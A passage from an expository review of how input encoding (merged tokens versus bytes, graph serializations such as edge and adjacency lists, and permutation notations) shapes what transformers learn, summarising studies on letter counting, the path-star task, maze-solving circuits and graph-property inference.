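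In their revised paper, Rajaraman and colleagues report that networks can learn such sources from single letters, without merged tokens, when training runs for about 8,000 iterations instead of a few hundred. Learning is extremely slow and gets slower as the order of the source increases.

Depth also helps. In *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained networks with one attention head per layer on randomly drawn sources, whose probabilities the networks had to estimate from the sequence itself. With enough training, two layers could handle sources of order 4 and three could handle order 8, the highest order tested. For a source of order k, these networks find earlier places where the last k symbols occurred and count what came next. This extends the induction circuit to longer matches, and is quite different from using a table of token frequencies.

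The team proved that three layers can express this procedure for sources of any order, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) lowered the number to two. Its proof that training finds the solution covers only first-order sources and a simplified network.

*Local to Global* (Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) proved that, at least in the simplest case of a single-layer network on a first-order source, the starting weights also help determine whether training reaches the best solution or the bad minimum.

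The original failure was therefore mostly due to slow training. Merging letters speeds up learning by making a very simple procedure nearly good enough. When Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran trained the same architecture on a first-order source with and without merging, the network with merged tokens learned faster but ended with a slightly higher loss.

### Smaller units and short windows

Small tokens can also make prediction harder in a way that longer training doesn't fix. *Effective Context in Transformers* (Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten, 2026) gives an example with four symbols, a, b, c and d, written as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose a model sees only the last three bits, and they are 101. If the last two bits form a symbol, it is b, and the next bit begins a new symbol. But if the first two bits form a symbol, the final 1 starts another, which must be c or d. The two cases can call for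 different predictions, but the model can't tell them apart.

Fesharaki and colleagues proved that splitting symbols this way can raise the lowest achievable loss, even if the window grows to cover the same number of symbols. The proof applies to models that see only the window and not its distance from the start of the text, so a positional encoding that reveals the boundaries between symbols could avoid the problem.

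Merging characters into larger tokens can shorten the window a transformer needs, because each token covers more text. On a two-letter source of order 12, a transformer that reads single letters needs a window of 12 tokens, while one that reads merged tokens could use fewer. The window must reliably cover enough letters, so a long average token length doesn't suffice if some windows contain mostly short tokens.

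### Learning how a token is spelled

If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", a network that has to count the r's receives two vectors that don't explicitly encode the letters. The tokens still determine the answer, since each has only one spelling. A network could store the number of r's in each token, one for "straw" and two for "berry", and add them, which takes fewer additions than counting letter by letter. But it has to learn such counts for tens of thousands of tokens, and predicting ordinary text seldom depends on them. When the data come from a Markov source, by contrast, every prediction trains the network on the facts about tokens that its task requires.

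Models get some of their evidence about spelling from text that spells words out. They also get it from variation in how the tokenizer splits related strings, as Uzan and Pinter (2025) note in *CharBench* when reviewing earlier work. For example, a misspelling or an unusual ending can break a word into shorter tokens that appear in much the same contexts as the whole word.

Larger models learn a good deal of spelling this way. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) reports that a model with 7.5 billion parameters and byte-pair tokens spelled 91.5 per cent of test words correctly. In preliminary trials for *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), models with around 3 billion parameters were not accurate enough to study, so the main experiments used models with about 7 billion. They also left out words of more than one token, because a split such as token/s gives away the last letter.

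*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) builds spelling into the token vectors by adding a vector for each of a token's characters and its position. This improved letter counting by 14.8 per cent, and the largest model answered that "strawberry" has three r's instead of two. But the models still couldn't reverse words, and wrote "wheat" when asked to write "wheat" backwards. Apparently, knowing which letters a token contains is enough to improve counting, but reversing a word also requires a procedure for writing them in a new order.

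### Counting and reversing in different formats

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, tested how much merged tokens interfere with such procedures. They asked GPT-4o mini to count one letter in random strings of two letters, such as a and b. Each string appeared in one of four formats. Plain strings produced tokens of several letters. When spaces or commas separated the letters, the separators usually merged with the letters next to them. The fourth format used extra separators to make each letter its own token. They tested 1,000 strings for each range of lengths, and the model answered either directly or after writing out its steps. The table gives its accuracy when counting a's.

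| Format | 10–20 letters, direct (%) | 10–20 letters, steps (%) | 30–40 letters, direct (%) | 30–40 letters, steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Spaces | 46.2 | 58.4 | 7.5 | 10.9 |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0 | 55.4 | 10.2 | 28.1 |
| One token per letter | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

When the model answers directly, separating the letters hardly matters for long strings, because it can't count that far. Written steps let it keep a running count, but only if it can go through the letters one at a time. On long plain strings, the steps made it slightly less accurate. Its wrong answers on plain strings were always too low, while those on separate letters were mostly off by one to three.

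Putting spaces between the letters already stops them from sharing tokens, but accuracy on short strings with steps was only 58.4 per cent in that format, compared with 96.8 per cent in the last one, so hidden letters don't explain all the differences in the table. A letter with a space attached may be less familiar to the model as a letter, or the extra separators in the last format may make it easier to keep track of the position. Accuracy also depended on which letter was counted. In the last format, the model counted b's in long strings correctly 70.8 per cent of the time, compared with 56.1 per cent for a's.

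Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for reversal. With written steps, the model reversed 46.0 per cent of random strings of 5 to 10 letters, and 70.0 per cent when the letters were in a list. For 15 to 20 letters, the figures were 2.5 and 20.1 per cent. In sorting, lists improved accuracy much more for digits (from 56.2 to 84.4 per cent for short inputs) than for letters (from 24.6 to 32.0 per cent). Separate tokens make each item visible, but the model must still have learned the order of the items and carry out the steps.

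Uzan and Pinter object that separators make the input longer, add noise and make the text less like what the model was trained on. These side effects would normally lower accuracy, so they probably don't explain the improvement. But the plain strings are unusual too, and training rarely requires a model to learn how a token such as abaa is spelled, so the improvement may be smaller for real words.

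### Letters in unchanged words

Uzan and Pinter left the input unchanged and compared words that the tokenizer happened to split differently. They tested seven models, all with byte-pair tokenizers, on 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a large text collection.

| Question | Average of seven models (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a letter occur? | 77.3 | 89.5 |
| How many different letters are there? | 48.0 | 65.5 |
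| Where does a letter first occur? | 43.6 | 64.7 |
| Where does it last occur? | 32.4 | 63.1 |

When models counted a letter, their accuracy barely correlated with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05 on average). It correlated more strongly with the word's length (−0.21) and the correct count (−0.31). When models found a letter's position, accuracy was lower if the letter was in a long token. Of the properties tested, token length had the strongest correlation with GPT-4o's accuracy, at about −0.25 for both questions. On average across the seven models, however, accuracy on first occurrences correlated more strongly with the letter's position (−0.31) than with token length (−0.23).

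Merging could still hurt counting despite the weak correlation. Every model in the comparison reads merged tokens, and cutting a word into three pieces instead of two still hides most of its letters. Comparing words therefore can't show how well the same model would count if it saw every letter.

The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and none of them reasons at length before answering. Uzan and Pinter point out that a model can avoid much of the difficulty by spelling the word out first or running a program. Once it has written the letters separately, it can count them from its own output, so it mainly has to spell the word correctly.

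### Models that read bytes

A model that reads bytes, the units in which computers store text, receives each letter of an English word separately. Researchers often use the CUTE benchmark to compare such models with subword models, which read characters merged into larger tokens. *StochasTok* (2025) lists CUTE's question types, which include spelling a word and editing its letters, for example adding "b" after every "e" in "there" to get "thebreb".

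In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained byte and subword models from scratch at five sizes. With 200 million parameters, the byte model scored 99.2 per cent on CUTE and the subword model 69.9. With 3 billion, the scores were 99.9 and 80.8, so the largest subword model was far behind the smallest byte model. The subword models scored lower even though both kinds had received additional training on similar tasks.

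Reading text as bytes takes more computation, because it produces about 4.6 times as many tokens as reading it as subwords. The byte models predicted text better than subword models of the same size, but the subword models predicted better when both were trained with the same amount of computation. When Wang and colleagues ran the subword models' layers four times, most of the byte models' advantage disappeared, so that advantage seems to come largely from doing more computation per word.

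The byte models also learned to group letters. When one of them copied a string of words without spaces, attention in its middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words. Wang and colleagues then replaced the activations in seven of the 28 layers with averages over short spans of text, which cut the number of positions to about a quarter. The model did nearly as well on several tasks without retraining. The same change made a subword model, whose tokens already cover several letters each, perform much worse.

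However, the grouping came partly from the input encoding and training setup. The network's input included extra vectors for strings of five to eight bytes, and for the first 30 per cent of training it read and predicted bytes in groups of four.

Other byte models are built to combine bytes into larger chunks, process the chunks in their middle layers and convert them back into bytes. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) compared such designs with a plain byte model. The plain model did best on CUTE, by 5 per cent, but there was no clear winner on general benchmarks. Models whose attention worked mostly on whole words did substantially worse on CUTE than models that kept attention between individual characters, even when the latter worked on words in other parts of the network.

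### Matching tokens to the task

CUTE asks for the same edits to the letters of a word and to the words of a sentence, so it can show whether merging helps when the task is about words. *From Bytes to Ideas* compared its 7.5-billion-parameter subword model with AU-Net, which reads bytes and groups them inside the network:

| Task | Words, subword (%) | Words, AU-Net (%) | Letters, subword (%) | Letters, AU-Net (%) |
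|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether it is present | 69.9 | 61.3 | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| Delete | 29.6 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 22.3 |
| Insert | 15.9 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Substitute | 37.5 | 21.2 | 7.6 | 12.3 |
| Swap | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The subword model did better on every word task, while AU-Net did better on three of the five letter tasks and on spelling (97.3 against 91.5 per cent). Merging tends to help when the tokens match the units the task depends on. Predicting Markov text depends on which strings are common, and a good tokenizer turns those strings into tokens. But merging hides individual letters, which a network needs for a task like deleting a letter.

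Even with a good match, AU-Net hardly ever swapped two letters correctly, although it could spell almost every word. *Bolmo* (2025) helps to separate the effect of the tokens from that of training. It converted Olmo 3, a subword model, into one that reads bytes, and trained it further on data that included about 75 million tokens of letter tasks. Without these tasks, the byte models did not learn about the letters in words during their short training. The converted model scored 78.6 on CUTE, compared with 56.9 for the original. But Olmo 3 reached 72.9 with the same additional training and its old tokenizer, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came from the training and the rest from reading bytes.

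## How graphs and paths are written down

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as a road map, a family tree or a maze. Unlike text and numbers, a graph has no natural order, so anyone who gives one to a transformer has to decide how to order and group its edges. The result is called a serialization, and every graph has many of them.

### One graph in three layouts

Take a graph with seven nodes and six edges, each pointing one way. Two arms leave node 3. One runs 3 → 7 → 1 → 5 and the other 3 → 2 → 6 → 4. Here are three common ways to write it:

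| Serialization | Written form |
|---|---|
| Shuffled edge list | 1 5 ; 3 2 ; 6 4 ; 7 1 ; 3 7 ; 2 6 |
| Adjacency list | 1: 5 ; 2: 6 ; 3: 2 7 ; 6: 4 ; 7: 1 |
| Two-row edge index | 1 3 6 7 3 2 ; 5 2 4 1 7 6 |

Suppose a network has to find the nodes that node 3 leads to, which are 2 and 7. In the edge list, they appear in two separate places, so attention must find every edge that begins with 3 and take the token after the 3. This is similar to what an induction circuit does, except that attention needs all the matches. In the adjacency list, attention only has to find the entry for 3, which lists both neighbours together.

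In the edge index, the top row lists each edge's start node and the bottom row lists its end node. Node 3 is in the second and fifth places of the top row, so attention has to find the second and fifth places of the bottom row. Each matching entry is seven tokens later when there are six edges and a separator, but eleven tokens later when there are ten edges. This is the same difficulty as lining up the digits of two numbers whose length varies.

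Other questions are easier to answer with other layouts. To find which node leads to 7, a network can find 7 at the end of an edge in the edge list and take the token before it. In the adjacency list, 7 is the second neighbour in the entry for 3, and in a larger graph the node that heads the entry could be any number of tokens back. If edges have no direction, an edge list that includes each edge once may put a node's neighbours on either side of it, while an adjacency list normally repeats each edge under both nodes.

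### The path-star task

The example graph is a small path-star graph, a type that Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to test whether transformers can learn to plan ahead. In a path-star graph, several arms of equal length extend from a start node. The network receives a shuffled edge list, the start node and a goal, which is the last node of one arm, and must output the path from start to goal. With start 3 and goal 5, the answer is 3 7 1 5.

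The only choice is at 3, where the path can go to 7 or 2. A person would probably trace the path back from the goal, going from 5 to 1, then to 7, then to 3. A network that writes the path forwards has to do all this before it writes the 7.

Ordinary next-token training gives the network little reason to learn this, because it feeds in the correct previous nodes at every step:

- To predict 7, the network has to trace the path back from 5.
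- To predict 1, it already has the 7, so it only needs to find the edge that begins with 7.
- To predict 5, it already has the 1, so it only needs the edge that begins with 1. It could also copy the goal from the question.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the one-step lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The lookup is easy, so the network soon learns it, and the losses on all the later nodes fall to almost zero. From then on, only the loss on the first node, −log p(7), can train the network to trace the path.

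Partial progress does not lower that loss. A network that gets one step of the tracing wrong ends up at an unrelated node, and its answer is no better than a guess. Suppose the network could use any of ten simple operations at each of four steps. There are 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations, and only the correct one lowers the loss. Under assumptions of this kind, Bachmann and Nagarajan show that learning time grows exponentially with the number of steps. They acknowledge that path-star graphs may be easier, because every step is the same operation. A learner inclined to repeat one operation would have only ten possibilities to try.

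Writing the path from goal to start, as 5 1 7 3, removes the difficulty. Only one edge leads into each node on the way, so the network can find every node with a one-step lookup. This order makes the answer easiest to work out, just as writing the lowest digit first does for sums.

### Forward and reversed paths

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 graphs of one shape, with node labels drawn at random from 0 to 99, and tested them on new graphs of that shape. They trained GPT-Mini (a 12-layer transformer) and Mamba (a recurrent network) from scratch, while GPT2-Large was already pretrained on ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of test paths each network got completely right. Path lengths include the start node.

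| Arms | Nodes per path | Guessing an arm | GPT-Mini, forward | GPT2-Large, forward | Mamba, forward | GPT-Mini, reversed | GPT2-Large, reversed | Mamba, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 96.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
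| 20 | 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

On graphs with up to ten arms, all the networks did about as well as guessing when they wrote the path forwards, and nearly perfectly when they wrote it backwards. With 20 arms, the two networks trained from scratch failed in both directions, so reversing the path isn't always enough on large graphs.

To test for the one-step lookup, the researchers gave the forward networks a randomly chosen first node and let them continue. On graphs with up to ten arms, the networks followed that node's arm to its end at least 95.9 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. This is good evidence that the networks use the lookup, because a network that was still heading for the goal would have behaved differently. The test doesn't show which attention heads carry out the lookup.

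The first step is hard to learn even without the lookup. When GPT2-Large trained on the first node alone, with no later nodes to look up, its accuracy stayed at chance (50.2 per cent with two arms and 10.4 per cent with ten). The later nodes could have helped the model learn the first step, but they don't once it has learned to predict them by lookup.

In another experiment, the network was trained with dummy tokens in place of the correct path in its input, but still had to predict every node. GPT2-Large learned the forward path on four of six graph shapes, with at least 97.8 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy rose first on the later nodes, as we would expect if it was learning to work backwards from the goal. GPT-Mini learned only the smallest graph and Mamba learned none, apparently because without the lookup, the task was too hard for them to fit even the training data.

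### Keeping the arms in order

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) asked how much of the difficulty comes from the way the graph is written. He trained six-layer transformers on graphs with five nodes per path, using 11 random seeds per setting, and counted a run as successful if it got at least 95 per cent of the paths right. In some settings he shuffled all the edges. In others he shuffled only the arms and kept each arm's edges together and in order, as in 3 2 ; 2 6 ; 6 4 ; 3 7 ; 7 1 ; 1 5. He also moved the question (the start node and the goal) to the beginning. The table shows the percentage of successful runs for decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which each position can attend only to earlier ones.

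| What he shuffled | Position of the question | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | After the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edges | Before the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arms | After the graph | 100 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Arms | Before the graph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All four settings used the same graphs, answers and training objective, and in each the network could look up the later nodes from the earlier ones. The lookup alone therefore can't explain the failure.

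The position of the question matters because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The network can use the goal while processing each edge if the question comes before the graph, but not if it comes after.

When the arms are kept in order, a network can also find the goal in the edge list and jump back by a fixed distance, without following any edges. In 3 7 ; 7 1 ; 1 5, for example, the first node of the arm is six tokens before the goal, and the same is true of every arm of that length. Frydenlund wrote this procedure as a program in the transformer language RASP, and it needed the same number of layers however long the arms were. With shuffled edges, the number of layers was proportional to the length of the arm in his simplest programs and to the logarithm of that length in a more complicated one. The networks' success with ordered arms therefore doesn't show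 that they learned to trace a path. Frydenlund didn't examine their internals, so it's unclear whether they used the jump.

He also proved with a RASP program that a decoder-only transformer can express a solution for shuffled edges. This solution is more complicated than the others because information can only flow to later tokens. If 7 1 comes before 1 5, the network can connect 7 to 5 at 1 5, by matching the first node of that edge with the second node of an earlier one. If 1 5 comes first, the network can only make the connection at 7 1, by matching the second node of that edge with the first node of an earlier one. A shuffled list contains both cases, so the network needs both rules.

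Other kinds of transformer could learn from shuffled edges. Frydenlund trained an encoder-only transformer, in which every position can attend to every other, to fill in hidden nodes of the path. He also gave it the same graph several times with different goals. With 100 possible labels, even two short arms allow more than 10¹⁸ combinations of graph and goal, so a network that rarely sees the same graph twice can learn accidental links between labels and answers. With this extra data and more layers, 91 to 100 per cent of runs succeeded for every number of arms.

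An encoder-decoder transformer also learned the task in some runs. In its best setting, it succeeded in 45 per cent of runs on graphs with three arms. It uses unrestricted attention over the graph but is trained to produce the path by ordinary next-token prediction, with the correct previous nodes as input. Training this way can therefore teach the first step, although not reliably.

### Shorter problems within the long one

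Frydenlund later got decoder-only transformers to learn the task too (*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, 2025). He put the question first, generated new graphs throughout training and used no more labels than a graph had nodes. But when the edges were fully shuffled, the transformers failed even on graphs of nine nodes.

One remedy was to keep each arm's edges in order but mix them with the other arms' edges, as in 3 2 ; 3 7 ; 7 1 ; 2 6 ; 1 5 ; 6 4. The network can no longer jump a fixed distance to find the next edge, but it needs only one of the two matching rules. Networks learned small graphs in this form, but not reliably once a path had nine nodes. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from having to handle both orders.

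Other remedies left the edges fully shuffled and changed the training:

| Change in training | What the network has to practise |
|---|---|
| Hide or replace some of the correct nodes in the input | Following several edges at once to bridge the gap |
| Predict all the remaining nodes at each step | Looking further ahead than the next edge |
| Name any node on the arm as the goal | Tracing back over fewer edges |
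| Vary the length of the arms | Tracing back over fewer edges |
| Train on branching trees and test on path-star graphs | Choosing a branch at several points along the path |

Each of these changes made at least some small graphs learnable, but none worked reliably as the arms became longer or more numerous. Frydenlund argues that they all break the long problem into shorter ones. With 1 as the goal in the example graph, the network only has to learn that 7 leads to 1. It can then extend this by one edge to handle 5. In the original task, the network is trained only on full-length paths, so it has no easier case to start from.

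When any node on the arm can be named as the goal, the network can still find every later node with a one-step lookup. It learns the task anyway, so training doesn't have to prevent the lookup. Hiding nodes, by contrast, both blocks some lookups and creates shorter problems, so its success doesn't show which effect matters. The same is true of Bachmann and Nagarajan's dummy tokens.

These remedies are fragile. Another group had tried naming random nodes as goals and found the task remained unlearnable. When Frydenlund went back to a fixed dataset, 100 possible labels, and a question placed after the graph, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded.

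He also doubts that the task is mainly about planning. In one experiment, the network first had to write out the first and last node of every arm in pairs, so it didn't have to choose an arm at that stage. The network learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. The networks learned to recognize the first nodes, which are next to the start, and the last nodes, which occur in only one edge. They could also sort them by number, but they couldn't match each first node to its last node. The hard part seems to be joining edges from a shuffled list.

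Frydenlund agrees with Bachmann and Nagarajan that once a network has learned the one-step lookup, only the first node still provides a training signal for tracing the path. Their results differ on whether next-token training can overcome this, with Frydenlund's showing that it can, at least on small graphs. But apart from the test with a random first node, nearly all the evidence is accuracy measurements. Frydenlund infers what the successful networks compute from what each kind of training should teach them, and does not examine their internal computations.

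### How maze-solving transformers store connections

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) looked inside transformers that solve mazes, a closely related task. They gave each cell of a seven-by-seven grid its own token and wrote the maze as a shuffled list of connections, such as `(4,4) <--> (4,5) ;`, followed by the start and the target. The network then wrote the path from start to target.

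A six-layer transformer with learned position vectors solved 96.6 per cent of the mazes, and one with rotary positions (rotated queries and keys) solved 94.3 per cent. Each model had about 19 million parameters.

So these networks learned to write forward paths from shuffled edge lists, which the path-star networks failed to do. This fits Frydenlund's argument, because mazes have paths of many lengths and choices along the way. But maze cells also have fixed places on the grid, so each has at most four possible neighbours. Random node labels don't narrow down a node's neighbours in this way, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters.

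In both networks, attention heads in the first layer gathered each connection at the semicolon after it. In `(4,4) <--> (4,5) ;`, the semicolon attended one and three tokens back, where the two cells are. Three of the eight heads did this in the learned-position network, and all four did in the rotary one. Each end of an edge in an edge list is always a fixed distance from the separator, so this is a simple way to combine them.

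The three heads in the learned-position network divided the cells roughly like the colours of a chessboard. One mainly handled cells whose row and column numbers have an even sum, and the other two mainly handled those with an odd sum. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so every connection joins one cell of each colour. The network also depended on absolute position in a strange way. After about the hundredth token, the heads attended to the tokens five and seven positions back, which were the cells of the previous connection.

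To see how the networks stored the connections, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after the first layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They used decision trees to find which features showed that a particular connection was present. The rotary network had a single feature for each connection, while the learned-position network had a specific feature for each connection plus a general one that was active at semicolons.

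Interventions confirmed that the networks used these features. When the researchers switched on the feature for a connection that wasn't in the maze, the network could reroute its path through the wall there. Switching features on generally changed the path more reliably than switching them off. Replacing the output of a first-layer head with its average from mazes without the connection weakened the corresponding feature, so the attention patterns and the features seem to be part of the same mechanism.

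The two networks therefore represented the same written maze differently, which suggests they differed in mechanism as well as accuracy. Spies and colleagues suggest that the learned-position network didn't fully separate information about the maze from information about token position. But they examined only one network of each kind, and the two also had different numbers of heads. A second autoencoder trained on the learned-position network found the same pair of features, which makes a fault in the autoencoder less likely, but another training run of the network might still have produced a different representation.

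They have better evidence that the positional encoding affects generalization. Among all the networks they trained while searching for good settings, only those with rotary positions could handle mazes with more connections than those in training. The learned-position network failed on these longer inputs, but when the researchers added a connection by switching on the connection's feature, without adding tokens, the network took it into account in 35 per cent of cases. Its path-finding could therefore handle an extra connection at least sometimes, so part of the failure on longer lists probably comes from reading the tokens.

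The study explains how the networks store a maze but not how they find the path. It also used only one layout. An adjacency list would put several neighbours after one cell, so heads that attend one and three tokens back from a separator would no longer be enough. Training the same network on both layouts would show whether it gathers the connections differently but still learns the same features.

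### Equivalent graphs in language models

A language model that answers questions about graphs should give the same answer however the graph is written down. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 49 kinds of graph problem, with 100 graphs each. The tests varied the node labels, the layout and order of the edges, and the syntax (plain text, a data format or program code). The models produced more than 1.5 million answers in total.

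The six models were Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, two G1 models of the same sizes, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion. G1 is Qwen2.5 trained further on graph problems, first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning. Comparing G1 with Qwen2.5 shows whether this training makes a model less sensitive to how a graph is written.

Whether G1 or Qwen is more sensitive to node labels depends on the measure. When Herbst and colleagues renumbered the nodes of each graph in ten random ways, G1's numerical answers varied less than Qwen's. But G1's accuracy changed more than Qwen's when they replaced the original labels with random ones. One reason is that the original data had patterns that G1 could exploit. In one task, which requires pairing nodes from two groups, the correct solution always put the low numbers in one group and the high numbers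 in the other. Random labels remove this pattern, and G1's accuracy drops. G1's answers seem to be more consistent mainly because it is better at the tasks, although on some of the hardest ones its answers became more consistent without becoming much more accurate.

G1 was also the most sensitive to the layout. Its accuracy with a sorted edge list was about the same as with its training format, an edge list in a different order. With adjacency lists, accuracy fell most on counting edges and calculating graph density, which are both easier if each edge appears once. Repeating every edge in both directions also lowered accuracy most on these tasks. A model that simply counts the listed pairs would get twice the right number. Adjacency matrices, which have an entry for every possible pair of nodes, often reduced accuracy considerably.

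Shuffling an edge list hurt performance more than shuffling an adjacency list. In a sorted edge list, edges that begin at the same node are next to each other, and shuffling scatters them. An adjacency list keeps each node's neighbours together even when shuffled. Herbst and colleagues think this is why adjacency lists are more robust, but they measured only the models' outputs, so they can't tell whether attention works differently on the two formats.

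For syntax, they compared the original text format with JSON and with code for two graph libraries, NetworkX and PyG. They measured how much accuracy on each task varied across the four formats. The table gives the average standard deviation in percentage points.

| Model | Variation between formats |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.86 |
| G1 3B | 9.69 |
| G1 7B | 10.51 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 5.41 |
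| gpt-oss 120B | 3.45 |

Additional training on graph problems made models with the same architecture more sensitive to syntax. The 7-billion-parameter G1 model did best with its training format on 28 of the 49 tasks, while the corresponding Qwen model did best with JSON on 24.

Much of G1's variation came from PyG, a format with which the models generally did poorly. PyG normally stores a graph as a two-row edge index, so the models may have had trouble matching entries across the rows. The format may also have been unfamiliar to them, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

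The largest model, gpt-oss, was 88 per cent accurate with every format except PyG. Herbst and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. But unlike Qwen, gpt-oss also reasons in writing before it answers, so it could rewrite an awkward list in a more convenient form.

### Edge lists and adjacency lists in small models

Two studies by Michal Podstawski compare edge lists and adjacency lists more directly, using the same three small models: Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5 3B. The models estimated twelve properties of a graph, such as its average number of edges per node, its number of triangles and the greatest distance between any two nodes. Both layouts began with the number of nodes and edges.

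*Graph Property Inference in Small Language Models* (Podstawski, 2026) tested models without additional training on graphs written as adjacency lists or edge lists. The models did badly with both. In every setting, their typical error was larger than the standard deviation of the true values, so always guessing the average would have been better. Adjacency lists usually did slightly better than edge lists. However, when Llama's answer was the average of up to 15 separate attempts, its error was slightly lower with edge lists. When Phi wrote out its reasoning once, edge lists did better on one measure of error and adjacency lists did better on another.

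*Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference* (Podstawski, 2026) trained models on 1,200 graphs with 20 to 30 nodes, separately for each layout. The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if a model puts the graphs in the right order for a property and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. The table gives the average over the twelve properties.

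| Model | Layout | No graph training, 20–30 nodes | After training, 20–30 nodes | After training, 140–150 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Adjacency list | 0.259 | 0.985 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edge list | 0.145 | 0.975 | 0.658 |
| Phi-4-mini | Adjacency list | 0.164 | 0.984 | 0.749 |
| Phi-4-mini | Edge list | 0.158 | 0.975 | 0.647 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Adjacency list | 0.261 | 0.987 | 0.847 |
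| Qwen2.5 3B | Edge list | 0.246 | 0.977 | 0.596 |

After training, the layout makes almost no difference to the ranking of graphs within the training size range. On the largest graphs, adjacency lists lead by about 0.1 for two of the models and 0.25 for Qwen. A test limited to the training sizes would therefore wrongly suggest that training had removed the sensitivity to layout. Adjacency lists did better in 38 of the 39 comparisons across models and size ranges, the exception being Llama on graphs with 110 to 120 nodes.

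The layout also mattered when the models had to handle a new type of graph. Podstawski generated graphs by three random methods, trained the models on two and tested them on the third. When the new graphs had a few heavily connected hubs, the rank correlations were 0.94 to 0.96 with adjacency lists and 0.88 to 0.91 with edge lists. The models' estimates explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in the true values with adjacency lists, but only 6 to 26 per cent with edge lists. With edge lists, the models still ranked the graphs roughly correctly but estimated the actual values poorly.

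Unlike the G1 results, these differences can't be explained by unfamiliarity with the format, because each model was tested on the layout it had trained on. Podstawski suggests that adjacency lists let attention collect a node's neighbours from a short stretch of text, while edge lists spread them further apart as the graph grows. This would explain why the gap widens, but the study doesn't measure attention or intervene on it. The models may follow the same procedure with both layouts and make more mistakes when the neighbours are far apart. To find out, one could patch activations between two graphs that differ in a single edge, in both layouts, and compare which heads carry the change.

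## What interpretability findings carry over from one encoding to another

Interpretability researchers usually study a model that has used only one encoding. When they find a circuit, they can't tell whether every network would need it for the task or only networks given that encoding. Training networks on the same objects in several encodings can help separate these possibilities. Permutations, or rearrangements of a list, suit this experiment because mathematicians have many ways of writing them.

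### One permutation in two notations

The permutation that sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1, 3 to 2, 4 to 5 and 5 to 4 is written 3 1 2 5 4 in one-line notation, which lists the destinations in order. Cycle notation follows each element until it returns to its starting point. Here 1 goes to 3, 3 goes to 2 and 2 goes back to 1, while 4 and 5 swap, so the permutation is written (1 3 2)(4 5).

To count a permutation's cycles in cycle notation, a network only has to count the pairs of brackets, but in one-line notation it has to follow each cycle from position to position. The longest increasing subsequence is the largest selection of numbers that increase from left to right, whether or not they are adjacent. In 3 1 2 5 4, it is 1 2 5 or 1 2 4. It is easier to find in one-line notation, because cycle notation puts the numbers in a different order and a network has to work out which number belongs in each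 position before it can compare them.

In *Probing the effect of data representation on transformer learning*, Scullen, Kvinge and Jenne (2026) trained small transformers to compute statistics like these from several notations. They compared the networks using linear probes, ablations of attention heads, and measures of activation similarity. Networks that computed the length of the longest increasing subsequence learned similar internal computations from different notations. For other statistics the results varied more, and some networks learned algorithms specific to their notation, so whether a mechanism carries over depends on the task.

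One possible explanation is that some notations offer a shortcut. A network that has learned to count brackets then gains nothing from tracing destinations. If no notation offers one, the networks may all have to reconstruct the same information first, and they can then perform the same computation on it.

Accuracy alone might not have revealed these differences. An earlier workshop paper, *Permutations as a testbed for studying the effect of input representations*, found that networks given enough examples learned most tasks in any notation. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that two networks can learn different algorithms even from the same notation.

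### One network trained on six notations

Kvinge (2026), in *PermuFormer*, trained a single 75-million-parameter network to use six notations for permutations. It learned 306 tasks on permutations of up to 11 elements, including translating between notations, computing statistics and combining permutations. The table shows the earlier example in three of the notations, each of which makes a different statistic easy to read.

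| Notation | The example | Statistic it makes easy |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle notation | (1 3 2)(4 5) | Number of cycles (2) |
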